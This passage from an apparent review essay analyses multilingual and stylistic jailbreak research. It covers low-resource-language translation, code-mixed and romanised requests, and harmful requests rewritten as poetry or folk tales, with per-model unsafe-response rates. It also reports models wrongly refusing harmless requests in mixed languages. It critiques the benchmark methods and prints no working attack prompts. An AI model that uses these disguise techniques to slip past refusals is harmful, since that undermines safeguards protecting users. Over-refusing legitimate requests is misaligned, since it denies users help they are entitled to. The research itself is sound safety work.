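They tested the method for choosing anchors on simulated data. It worked well when some requests became harder in translation and others became easier. When half of the requests had gaps and all of those became harder, it chose worse anchors than random selection would have. In a simulation based on the real estimates, with gaps in half of the requests, 27% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable, compared with 50% under random selection. The estimates of τ are therefore useful for finding problem requests, but their exact values depend on the assumptions.

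Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the model predicted whether held-back answers were safe. Their score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for ranking every safe answer above every unsafe one. On randomly chosen answers, the full model scored 0.94, compared with 0.89 without τ, so the request-specific gaps do improve prediction. The full model scored 0.875 on a language excluded from its training data. On an excluded model family, it scored 0.83, below the 0.86 achieved by a simple table of average rates for each request and language.

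### Models that are less safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave harmful answers most often in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Configurations of the same model are not independent evidence, but the proportion was similar when Zhang and colleagues used only one configuration per model, with 6 of 16 least safe in English. OpenAI's models mostly showed the expected pattern, with their highest rates of harmful answers in low-resource languages.

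The gap was large for Grok, whose unsafe-response rate across its configurations was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The rates were 35.4% and 18.8% for the versions that do not reason before answering, and 10.0% and 6.8% for the reasoning versions. The reversal matters much less in practice for DeepSeek, because its overall unsafe-response rate was only about 3%.

A model might look safer in Bengali only because it does not understand the request. Zhang and colleagues had a second language model check Grok's answers for signs of this, such as a statement that Grok could not read the language or a reply unrelated to the request. The second model found such signs in 2.2% of the answers in three low-resource languages. Removing those answers changed the rates by less than one percentage point, and English remained 6 to 9 points less safe.

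This check rules out obvious failures of understanding but not partial ones. Under its instructions, any refusal of a harmful request counted as genuine. A model that recognised one alarming word in a Javanese request and declined would pass, even if it did not understand what the user wanted. Asking the model to summarise the request, as Nawal and colleagues did, would be a better test.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, the test set from *All Languages Matter* (2023), which covers 14 safety scenarios in ten languages. Again 22 configurations, this time out of 53, were least safe in English. The total matched partly by coincidence, because eight Grok configurations no longer showed the reversal and eight more from OpenAI now did. The reversal therefore isn't limited to MultiJail, but whether a model shows it depends on the questions.

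Nobody has yet explained the reversal. Translation may weaken requests written by English speakers, so they work best in English. Zhang and colleagues reply that this should affect all the model families, but only some show the pattern. This is a reasonable argument against translation as the whole explanation, though models with different training could respond differently to the same weakened request. Developers may also have made different choices about when their models should refuse.

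Another possibility is that some models refuse more of everything outside English. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested harmless requests as well as harmful ones and found signs of this in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model scored better on safety in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it also tended to treat harmless requests in those languages as harmful. Zhang and colleagues had no matched set of harmless requests, so their data cannot show whether Grok is better at recognising harm in Bengali or just more reluctant to answer.

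*Minionese*, a 2026 test set in 18 languages, reports that requests which models reliably refuse in English can still get harmful answers in other languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, translated 6,000 requests about subjects such as caste, religion and health into 12 South Asian languages. Agreement between languages across ten models was only 12.8%. *LLMs Lost in Translation* found that models were often inconsistent even across high-resource languages, using 15,000 prompts in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

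A language's resource level is therefore only a rough guide to risk. It predicted the 2023 results fairly well because models then had similar strengths and weaknesses. By 2026, the choice of model mattered at least as much, with overall unsafe-response rates ranging from 2.3% to 28.1% across the 61 configurations.

### How much translation quality matters

Zhang and colleagues compared τ with several measures of translation quality. Better translations had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was only about −0.10, which means translation quality accounted for about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers also rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings were even more weakly related to τ.

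This appears to contradict Marx and Dunaiski, but the two papers tested different kinds of translations. MultiJail's translations come from human translators, and the native speakers found notable problems in only 11% of the 945. When nearly all the translations are good, differences in quality cannot explain much. Marx and Dunaiski used Google Translate for four languages with very little text online, and the quality of those translations varied far more.

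The studies also measured different outcomes. Marx and Dunaiski compared success rates between whole languages, while τ covers only what is left after Zhang and colleagues remove the general effect of each language. If every Javanese translation were equally clumsy, all the requests would be harder for the models to understand, but γ and δ would absorb most of the effect and τ would hardly change. The 1% therefore describes differences between requests within a language, and doesn't show that translation explains only 1% of the safety gap between English and Javanese.

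Deng and colleagues ran the most direct test of translation quality, since they changed only the translation. Across nine languages, ChatGPT's unsafe-response rate averaged 10.19% with human translations and 11.15% with machine translations of the same requests. The difference may not stay this small for languages that machines translate much worse.

An average can also hide a few serious errors. Among the translations that native speakers rated, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations with extreme values of τ, compared with about two expected by chance. In one, a question about starting a car without its key had become a question about warming it up. Answering that question is harmless, but the test counts the answer as a safety failure. Translations of this request account for 7 of the 15 largest gaps in the study. Because the request belongs to the theft category, this also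 weakens the finding that requests about theft have especially large gaps between languages.

Translation errors can bias a test in either direction. If the translator turns "Tell me how the novel ends" into "Tell me how long the novel is", the library's assistant will answer, and the test will record a leak that never happened. Errors like this make a language look less safe than it is, as with the Latvian requests that Kanepajs and colleagues reviewed. If the translation is gibberish, the assistant won't reveal anything, and the test may count this as protecting the ending, which makes the language look safer than it is. A test with many errors of both kinds might have a plausible average and still be wrong about most of the affected requests.

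Removing badly translated requests can skew the sample. Marx and Dunaiski kept the 47 requests that survived a round trip through Google Translate almost unchanged, and these may well be shorter and plainer than the rest. Their results may not apply to requests that contain slang or complicated sentences. Correcting the translations by hand avoids this problem but costs more.

Even a perfect translation can change how a request comes across. Native speakers examined 30 translations that had top marks for quality but extreme values of τ. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or to American social security numbers. In five of the 12, the request seemed less threatening or specific, or had a different level of formality. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues present this only as a possible cause of the extreme values. Still, the finding suggests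 that a translated test partly measures how well a model handles American concerns in other languages.

### Tests written for the language itself

The alternative is to collect or write harmful requests in each language. Ning and colleagues' LinguaSafe, which has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, combines text that people wrote in those languages, translations from English, and translations adapted to the local culture. The researchers checked 500 adapted entries each in Bengali and Malay, and found errors in 71% of a language model's first attempts in Bengali and 36% in Malay. A second round of automatic checks and corrections, followed by human review, reduced these shares to 12% and 3%. Any test that uses a language model's unchecked translations could have similar problems.

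LinguaSafe's results don't closely follow the languages' resource levels. Its vulnerability score combines errors in recognising harmful text with the rate of unsafe answers, and a lower score is better. GPT-4o did best in English, with 15.6, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, scored 21.2 in Chinese and 27.6 in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 5.9 to 28.3, with the worst in a medium-resource language.

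Some of these differences may come from the questions, because LinguaSafe does not contain the same ones in every language. If a model scores worse in Hungarian than in Korean, it may be less safe in Hungarian, or the Hungarian questions may be harder. Ning and colleagues could also have introduced a bias when they collected native text, because they used two guard models, including Llama Guard 3, to pick out harmful text. If those classifiers miss certain kinds of harmful Hungarian, the test will contain few examples of them, and a model with the same weakness will look safer than it is.

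*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) organises its test by country instead. The test has 5,500 cases across ten country-language pairs. Most are harmful requests, and the rest test whether a model notices a local taboo in an ordinary task. Half of the categories of harmful request are the same for every country, and half are country-specific. The South Korean part, for instance, covers fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large deposit instead of monthly rent. A translated version of a general English test would not include this kind of fraud. Language models wrote the requests, and two native speakers per country chose which to keep.

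The rates in XL-SafetyBench are far higher than those for plain translations. GPT-5.4 gave at least partly harmful answers to 47.1% of the requests on average. But Choi and colleagues had an automated system disguise each request, and they kept only versions that had already succeeded against one of three other models. Their figure therefore cannot be compared with the single-digit rates of most of Marx and Dunaiski's models. It also does not show that safety in other languages has got worse. GPT-5.4's rate was 40.4% for the United States and ranged from 33.8% to 63.8% across all ten countries, and two countries had lower rates than the United States.

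Choi and colleagues also reported how often a model gave an irrelevant or incoherent answer. Among 27 models they call local, as opposed to the ten leading ones, this rate correlated at −0.81 with attack success. The local models that looked safest were often those that failed to address the request. MultiJail had shown the same problem with Llama 2 in 2023.

Translated requests let researchers compare how a model handles the same request in different languages, provided that someone checks the translations. Native requests show how a model handles the harms that its users are likely to encounter, but they make it hard to tell whether one language is safer than another. XL-SafetyBench compromises by covering the same categories of harm everywhere but using local banks, laws and messaging apps in its requests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing test set fully combines native writing,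 comparability across languages and clearly harmful requests. MultiJail's requests are not all clearly harmful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English ones as open to a harmless reading, including one about how to protect a credit card from criminals.

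## Experiments that mix languages within one request

A translated test request is in one language throughout, but many people mix languages when they write. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues describe code-switching as especially common in South Asia, Africa and Latin America in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025). Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues point out in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) that it is a normal way to communicate in much of Africa. A Hindi speaker asking the library's assistant how a novel ends might type "Is novel ka ending kya hai?" The nouns "novel" and "ending" are English, but the grammar is Hindi, so linguists call Hindi the matrix language of the sentence.

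An English-only filter would detect "novel" and "ending" here but no question, while a Hindi-only filter would detect a question with its subject missing. Developers also have little mixed-language text to train on. When Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) wrote *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, labelled collections existed for only a few language pairs, all including English.

Mixing languages also changes how a model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A common English word is usually a single token, but a model might split "upanyas", the romanised Hindi word for a novel, into "up", "any" and "as", which have nothing to do with books. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, argue that a model can often recover the meaning of such fragments from context, because its pre-training included plenty of informal spelling.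 Safety training mostly uses standard spelling, so the tokens that a model learned to treat as warning signs may be missing from a mixed-language request.

### Many languages at once

Yoo and colleagues rewrote MultiJail's 315 harmful requests so that each one contained about eight languages on average. They tested ten models and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer contained anything unsafe, whether it contained a refusal, and whether it addressed what the user wanted. For six of the models, they also reported results for requests written only in English or only in one of three other languages.

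| Model | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in the worst other single language reported | Unsafe in mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 19.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.3% | 28.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.1% | 37.2% | 43.2% |

The average unsafe-response rate rose from 14% in English to 30% in mixed languages. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 46.7%, which doesn't follow from these results.

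Much of the increase also appears without any mixing. In five of the six models, safety was only 5 to 11 percentage points worse for mixed requests than for the worst single language in the table, and in Claude 3 Sonnet it was better. The gap may be overstated, because the table covers only four of the ten languages in the mixtures. In 2023 tests by Deng and colleagues, ChatGPT was least safe in one of the six missing languages.

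The English rates are surprisingly high for requests that GPT-4 had almost always handled safely in 2023, which seems to be due to the scoring. GPT-4o's answers to the English requests contained a refusal 99.2% of the time and something unsafe 13.7% of the time, so at least 12.8% of them contained both. With mixed languages, the refusal rate fell to 54.2%. The published figures don't include how many of the unsafe answers to mixed requests also contained a refusal, so the gap under a stricter definition of unsafe can't be calculated from them.

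Models sometimes failed to refuse because they misunderstood the request. GPT-4o addressed the user's intent in 89% of its answers in English but only 67% in mixed languages, and at least a fifth of its answers to the mixed requests were neither refusals nor unsafe. But misunderstanding can't explain the differences in safety between models. Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen 1.5 understood the mixed requests best, with scores of 80% and 85%, yet Claude had the lowest rate of unsafe responses and Qwen the highest. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Claude had an unfair advantage, since most of MultiJail's requests come from a dataset published by its developer, Anthropic, which may have used them in training.

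Yoo and colleagues also varied the mixtures, using about 161,000 requests and two models. Unsafe answers became more common as the number of languages grew, even from one to two, and as more of those languages were low-resource. In a separate comparison, they built the mixtures from machine translations instead of MultiJail's human ones. GPT-4o then understood more of the requests (87% instead of 67%) and gave slightly fewer unsafe answers (23.5% instead of 26.0%). They suggest that the human translators had used slang, which made the harmful intent less obvious. If so, part of the effect comes from word choice and has little to do with mixing.

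Song, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Blending*, reported even higher rates, with 67% unsafe answers from GPT-3.5 and 40% from GPT-4o. (Lemofouet and colleagues' review attributes the 40% figure to GPT-4, a different model.) The two rates are the highest among 53 language combinations, each tested with 120 harmful questions. GPT-4o's average across the combinations was just over 22%. In the twelve single languages they tested, its rate ranged from 0% in English to 5.8%.

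Song and colleagues had also told the models to reply in mixed languages, which strongly affected the results. For three of the combinations, they tested mixed requests and mixed replies separately. GPT-4o's average rate was 0% when only the reply was mixed, 13% when only the request was mixed, and 30% when both were. The 13% figure is the relevant one for disguised requests, and it is higher than the rate for any single language in the study, though only one of the ten languages in these three combinations had been tested on its own. They scored answers with Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text sounds and can easily miss dangerous instructions in polite wording.

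### Two languages at a time

Hardly anyone writes in eight languages at once, so mixtures of two better represent what a deployed system will receive. Aswal and Jaiswal tested 460 harmful requests in English and in a mixture of Hindi and English. When the requests had no added jailbreak instructions, switching from English to the mixture raised the unsafe-response rate in all four models: from 10% to 24% in GPT-4o mini, from 6% to 34% in Llama 3, from 24% to 65% in Gemma, and from 68% to 74% in Mistral.

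The models mostly understood these requests. When they didn't refuse, 89% to 99% of their answers were relevant to the request. Aswal and Jaiswal also put the same requests into Yoo and colleagues' many-language form, and relevance dropped to between 34% and 56%. Unsafe responses were no more common than with the Hindi and English mixture, and they were much less common in Gemma and Mistral. These results fit the two-factor model.

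Banerjee and colleagues found larger effects in three small open models when they mixed English with each of ten other languages. For 814 requests about widely recognised harms, the average unsafe-response rate rose from 9% to 68% in Phi, from 28% to 49% in Llama 3.1 and from 18% to 72% in Mistral. They also wrote roughly 300 requests involving local sensitivities, such as caste in India. Llama 3.1 and Mistral already gave harmful answers to about three quarters of these in English alone, so mixing made less difference, raising both rates to about 84%.

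Both studies compared mixed-language requests only with English ones. Neither group reported rates for the same requests entirely in Hindi, for example, so the rise could come from the Hindi as much as from the mixing. In Banerjee and colleagues' analysis, the answers to mixed requests were also in mixed language, and Song and colleagues had found that answering in mixed language can raise the rate considerably.

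### Misunderstanding and failing to refuse

*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) separates these causes most carefully, using spoken requests. It converted 100 harmful requests and 100 similar but harmless ones into synthetic speech in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in mixtures of each of the ten possible pairs. Native speakers checked the translations, the mixtures and the recordings. Nine models that accept audio then responded to the requests, and a judge model sorted the responses to the harmful ones into refusals, harmful answers and "deflections", which neither refuse nor address the request and usually mean that the model misunderstood it.

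| Average over nine models | One language | English and another language | Two languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% |
| Deflection | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Harmful answer | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |

Mixing English with another language hardly changed the results, but mixing two non-English languages lowered the refusal rate by almost 12 percentage points. Fewer than half of the lost refusals became harmful answers, and the rest became deflections. Counting every lost refusal as a safety failure would therefore have more than doubled the apparent increase in harmful answers.

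Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that misunderstanding can't explain the rise in harmful answers, because a model that hasn't understood a request can't give an on-topic harmful answer to it. Poorer understanding alone should have made harmful answers rarer. This happened with SALMoNN, which could barely transcribe speech in a separate test and whose rate of harmful answers fell from 24.8% to 10.7%. The rate rose from 6.8% to 16.8% for GPT-4o and from 2.7% to 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the safest model. Voxtral, which did well on several comprehension tests, gave harmful answers about half the time in every condition.

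The fall in refusals, which was statistically significant across the nine models (p = 0.012), is better established than the rise in harmful answers. Ceccatelli and colleagues checked the judge model against two human annotators and found that it almost never confused a refusal with a harmful answer. It was less reliable at telling harmful answers from deflections, especially in language pairs without English.

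SpeechJBB's harmless requests make it possible to check for false alarms, which the other studies of mixed language did not do. Yoo and colleagues also tested harmless mixed questions, but they measured only whether the models understood them. In SpeechJBB, the share of harmless requests that the models answered properly fell from 70.9% in one language to 55.7% when the requests mixed two languages other than English, while deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. The rest were refusals, which rose slightly, from about 25% to 28%, while refusals of harmful requests fell noticeably. The difference between the two refusal rates shrank from 57 percentage points to 42, so the models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and ordinary bilingual speakers would get both worse answers and weaker protection.

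SpeechJBB doesn't show whether mixing two languages is riskier than using the less safe one alone. The single-language average of 16.4% includes English, which was usually the safest. Even if English requests had produced no harmful answers, the other four languages would have averaged 20.5%, just below the 20.9% for their mixtures. Mixing therefore seems to add between about half a percentage point and four and a half points to the average of the languages involved. With an effect this small, the less safe language of a pair could easily have had a higher rate alone than in the mixture.

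### Romanised requests to chat models

Refusal rates can also be misleading for romanised text. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested ten open models on 200 harmful requests, written once in Arabic script and once in Latin letters. Llama 3.1 refused 91% of the requests in Arabic script and 11.5% of the romanised ones, and refusals fell in all ten models. However, most of the answers to romanised requests were off-topic, so the models gave out harmful information far less often than they failed to refuse.

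The models could often have understood the requests. Qwen3-4B refused only 5% of the romanised ones, but it picked the right Arabic original of a romanised request from among close paraphrases 78.5% of the time. The models began refusing again when they decoded the text before answering. A more capable model might decode the text unprompted, and then either refuse or comply.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, with requests in native script, Latin letters and a mixture of the two. Their "jailbreak success rate" was 75.5% in native script, 41.6% in romanised text and 48.8% in mixed script. The rate fell in every language, which seems encouraging for people who type in Latin letters.

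But the underlying tasks in this comparison were harmless. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri surrounded Wikipedia passages with pushy instructions like those used in jailbreaks, then asked the models to state in a fixed format whether they would comply, refuse or abstain. Agreeing to comply counted as a successful jailbreak. A lower rate could therefore mean that the models resisted the manipulation, rejected more harmless text, or failed to produce the required format, since the scoring treats malformed replies as abstentions. When the models could reply freely, almost all of them did the tasks almost every time, which is reasonable for harmless tasks. The result is evidence that script changes how models behave, but only weak evidence that romanised requests are safer.

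*BanglaShield* (2026) asked six chat models to rate the risk of prompts rather than answer them. The models labelled 47% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script as safe, and the share was higher for romanised versions at every level of severity. One model, Command A+, labelled 87.8% of the romanised unsafe prompts as safe. These labels are clearly errors, regardless of how the models would have answered the prompts.

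### Artificial mixtures and real speech

Software produced nearly all the mixed and romanised text in these experiments. Yoo and colleagues argue that unnatural wording matters little in their test because code-switched text is irregular anyway, but linguists would disagree, since bilingual people follow patterns when they mix languages. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of factual errors in Hindi and English, notes that replacing small grammatical words such as pronouns and conjunctions produces sentences that Hindi–English bilinguals wouldn't write. For example, "Is novel ka ending kya hai?" sounds natural, but replacing "ka" with the English "of" would make it unnatural. The study's researchers looked for naturally mixed questions and answers but couldn't obtain any, even though Hindi and English are one of the best-documented language pairs.

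Artificial text can be harder or easier for a model than text people actually write. A mixture of eight languages is probably harder than anything a bilingual person would write. Standardised romanisation is probably easier because it leaves out the variety of spellings people use, a limitation that Pattnayak and Chowdhuri acknowledge. Ceccatelli and colleagues used clean synthetic speech without background noise, hesitations or a range of accents. Their language mixtures are the most natural of those described here and produced some of the smallest increases in harmful answers, though differences in the models and languages could also explain the small increases.

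The alternative is to let people write their own test prompts. For *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image generators, people in the Global South wrote prompts in whatever languages they preferred. Some mixed languages without being told to, as in a harmless request for a picture of "dabbobi", the Hausa word for animals, on a ranch in the Nigerian state of Kano. Prompts like this show what real users send. But they have no exact counterpart in a single language, so they are better for finding failures than for measuring how much mixing contributes to them.

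## Experiments with poetry, stories and metaphor

A metaphor can disguise a request without mixing or switching languages. If the two-factor model holds, figurative wording should get harmful answers mainly from language models that interpret it well.

### How well models read metaphors

Language models were poor at this a few years ago. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language*, collected 10,256 newly invented metaphors and similes, in pairs with different meanings. One pair describes a woman's commitment as being as sturdy as oak or as sturdy as plywood, and the model has to decide in each case whether she was committed or uncommitted. If x is the figurative sentence, y₁ the right interpretation and y₂ the wrong one, the model's confidence in the right one is

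P(y₁ | x) = P(x, y₁) / [P(x, y₁) + P(x, y₂)]

where P(x, y) is the probability that the model gives to the sentence followed by that interpretation. An answer is correct if the result is above 0.5, so guessing scores about 50%.

The largest version of GPT-3 scored 68% without extra training, and ten human volunteers scored 94%. The 68% overstates the model's ability, because a model that rates "committed" as the likelier phrase whichever wood is mentioned still gets exactly one sentence right in each pair. The GPT models' scores fell steeply when Liu and colleagues gave credit only for getting both right. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, reached 90% after training on examples from the test's training set. A small safety classifier could probably learn to read metaphors too, though its task would be harder because it wouldn't have two interpretations to choose from.

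GPT-3 came out in 2020, so its score is a poor guide to current models. Jailbreak experiments offer some indirect evidence about later models. A model that answers a metaphorical request with specific harmful instructions must have understood the request, and many leading models of 2025 seem to have given such answers.

### Twenty poems and 1,200 conversions

The main evidence on verse comes from Icaro Lab, a joint group of Sapienza University of Rome and the AI safety company DexAI. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine developers. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each describing a harmful task through imagery and ending with one explicit instruction. They have published only a harmless imitation, which asks for a cake recipe.

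Every model received each poem once, and 62% of the answers were unsafe. GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems. Each model's rate is coarse because a single answer changes it by five percentage points. The poems have no prose versions for comparison, so the 62% doesn't show how much the verse contributed.

The larger experiment compared prose and verse versions of the same requests. The researchers took 1,200 harmful English requests from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each one as verse. They discarded conversions that no longer belonged to the original category of harm, which were fewer than 1% of the total. They then sent both versions of every request to all 25 models and collected about 60,000 answers. The unsafe-response rate was 8.08% for prose and 43.07% for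 verse, and it was higher for verse in all twelve categories of harm.

| Developer | Prose requests | Same requests in verse | Change (points) | Hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | +62.2 | 92% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | +56.9 | 88% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | +55.9 | 80% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | +48.8 | 87% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | +46.2 | 75% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | +38.2 | 70% |
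| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | +23.1 | 40% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | +7.0 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | +3.1 | 30% |

The last column averages the published rates for each developer's models. The paper's tables are more reliable than its text, which gives a range of 45% to 55% for Anthropic's models on the hand-written poems, while the table lists 10%, 35% and 45%.

Few of the models had rates near the overall average. On the converted requests, twelve were above 55% and seven were below 10%. The word "universal" in the title is too strong, because Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 2.3% in prose to 0.6% in verse.

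Some of the difference between developers arises because a model that is very safe in prose needs a larger change before its failures become visible. Comparing odds (unsafe answers divided by safe ones) reduces this problem. Verse multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by about 23 for DeepSeek's models and by about 2.6 for Anthropic's. Some developers' safeguards therefore seem to carry over to verse much better than others.

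In an interview for DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, noted that the hand-written poems worked best and inferred that humans are still better poets. But the two sets of poems also differ in subject matter, and the researchers chose the requests behind their own poems. The results table lists these poems as the "top 20", so they may be the best of a larger number.

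### Who judged the answers

Three judge models labelled the answers, and an answer counted as unsafe if at least two of them labelled it unsafe. Five people then gave 2,100 labels to a sample of 600 answers, about 1% of the total, although the paper's introduction gives the share as 5%. Bisconti and colleagues describe the agreement between people and judge models as strong but give no figure for it.

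All three judge models were also among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. A model that fails to recognize a request as harmful may also fail to recognize its own answer as harmful when judging it. That would make these three models look safer than they are, though the majority vote limits this bias.

The definition of "unsafe" probably matters more. It covers willing engagement with a harmful request, as well as instructions, technical details and advice that would help someone do harm. Suppose a reader asks the library's assistant in verse who the murderer is, and it replies, "Gladly! Let us follow the footprints to the guilty hand." The assistant has agreed to help but revealed nothing, and a judge could still reasonably label the reply unsafe under this definition. Some of the 43% may therefore be answers of little use to anyone.

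The researchers acknowledge that judge models tend to label too many answers unsafe, yet they call their own rates of unsafe answers a likely lower bound because they judged conservatively. Their main evidence is that their rates for prose are lower than those MLCommons had published for the same kind of request. But MLCommons used a different evaluation system, and the lower rates alone don't show which system was right. The gap between prose and verse is more reliable than either rate because the same judges labelled both sets of answers. The gap would be misleading only if the judges made more mistakes on answers to poems.

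### Whether verse is the cause

The conversions changed several things besides style, although Bisconti and colleagues describe the change of style as the only manipulation. DeepSeek-R1 copied the pattern of the hand-written poems, including the explicit instruction at the end, but the paper doesn't show that the prose originals end this way. If an original asks a vague question and its verse version asks for a full description, the tested model may give a more detailed and more harmful answer simply because the prompt asked for more detail.

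The poems are also much longer. In Sorokoletova and colleagues' follow-up experiments on Qwen3-14B, which used prose and verse of the same kind, the verse averaged 3.3 times the length of the prose. Their results also suggest that replacing alarming words with neutral ones, which people can do in prose too, matters more than rhyme or metre.

A cleaner experiment would change the form and the wording separately. The library's forbidden question could come in four versions, all of about the same length and all ending with the same kind of question or instruction:

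| | Literal wording | Figurative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "I've been reading since noon, so tell me who killed Lady Venn." | "Rain rinses the roof and the street. Whose hands will it not clean?" |
| Verse | "I've read since noon, it's almost ten, / so tell me who killed Lady Venn." | "Rain rinses roof and street and wall. / Whose hands will it not clean at all?" |

The poetry study compared only literal prose (top left) with figurative verse (bottom right). If verse itself were the cause, the literal rhyme about Lady Venn would get more unsafe answers than the literal prose beside it. If figurative wording were the cause, the prose sentence about rain would get as many unsafe answers as the poem.

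These objections don't make the result trivial, since a longer request or a clearer instruction alone seems unlikely to have raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 7.5% to 71.9%. The experiment is evidence that rewriting a request as figurative verse weakens many models' refusals, but much weaker evidence that the poetic form is the cause.

It's also unclear whether verse works better than other jailbreak techniques. When MLCommons rewrote its own requests using a range of known techniques, the average unsafe-response rate rose from 20.1% to 39.9%. Verse led to a similar rate, though the comparison is loose because the models and judges were different.

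Other styles can weaken refusals too. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that adding style patterns unrelated to a harmful request's meaning can make a model more likely to answer it. Extra training on data in a given style also made models more vulnerable to requests in that style. This need not contradict the idea that verse works because it is unfamiliar. Extra training can make a style familiar without teaching the model to refuse in it, which is still mismatched generalisation.

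A single model wrote all 1,200 conversions from one set of instructions, so the results may not generalise to other poems. The researchers have also kept the hand-written poems private to prevent misuse, which is sensible but means other groups cannot check the 62% figure.

The study also didn't test output filters separately. It used each developer's standard programming interface with default safety settings, so a refusal could have come from the model or from a filter the developer runs alongside it. A company that builds a product on the model may add its own output filters, which could catch many harmful answers because models often answer poetic prompts in plain prose.

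### Smaller and larger models

Bisconti and colleagues noticed that smaller models often refused more poems than larger ones from the same developer, though their full results are more mixed. Most of these companies don't publish their models' sizes, so the models in each closed family below are ordered by their place in the developer's product range.

| Family, smaller to larger | Unsafe on hand-written poems | Unsafe on converted verse |
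|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 | 0%, 5%, 10% | 1.5%, 3.7%, 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 10%, 45% | 0.6%, 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 75%, 90%, 100% | 64.8%, 65.8%, 66.7% |
| Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 Max | 70%, 90% | 69.1%, 55.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Maverick | 70%, 70% | 49.6%, 43.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4 | 45%, 35% | 35.6%, 34.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | 65%, 50% | 23.3%, 8.9% |

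The paper's main example, the GPT-5 figures for hand-written poems, is based on zero, one and two unsafe answers. The converted requests are a better test because there are 60 times as many. On those, the larger model was clearly less safe in two families (GPT-5 and Claude) and clearly safer in three (Qwen3, Llama 4 and gpt-oss). The differences for Gemini and Grok are small enough to be chance. The Claude results are also mixed, since Opus 4.1, from the tier above Sonnet, was safer than Sonnet 4.5 on both sets.

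The researchers suggest two reasons why smaller models did better in some model families. A small model may fail to decode the metaphor and so miss what the user is asking for. Nawal and colleagues found the same accidental protection with lower-resource languages. Or a small model may refuse whenever a message is confusing.

The two explanations predict different results. A model that can't decode a poem should often give harmless answers that miss the point, while a model that refuses when confused should also refuse harmless poems. The study can't distinguish the explanations because it counted both off-topic answers and refusals as safe, and it included no harmless poems. Asking each model to summarise the request, as Nawal and colleagues did, would help distinguish them.

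Differences in safety training could also produce the pattern, even if size had no effect. A model's developer was a far better predictor of its vulnerability than its size was, and models within a family may also have had different safety training.

### Stories and other literary forms

Icaro Lab next tried stories. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short tales containing harmful material and asked models to analyse them with a method from folklore studies. Across the same 25 models plus Gemini 3 Pro, 71.3% of the answers were unsafe, with rates ranging from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Scout.

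The figures of 62% for poems and 71.3% for tales aren't comparable, though the researchers describe the rise as an escalation. The prompts covered different requests, and the tales study used a narrower definition of "unsafe" that excludes responses that only express willingness to help. The researchers also didn't test plain versions of the requests in the tales study, so the effect of the story form is unknown. Some of the study's tables are captioned as covering only the ten most successful tales, yet they give the same overall rate as the table for all 40. If the 71.3% comes from the ten most successful tales, the rate for the full set would be lower.

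An unsafe answer also means something different here, because the user has already supplied some of the harmful content. Suppose a reader pastes in a summary of the detective novel that names the gardener as the culprit, and asks the library's assistant to explain each character's role. The assistant breaks its rule if it mentions the gardener's guilt, but it tells the reader nothing new. A harmful answer to a tale would be worse if the model added details the tale left out, but the published rates don't distinguish added details from repeated ones.

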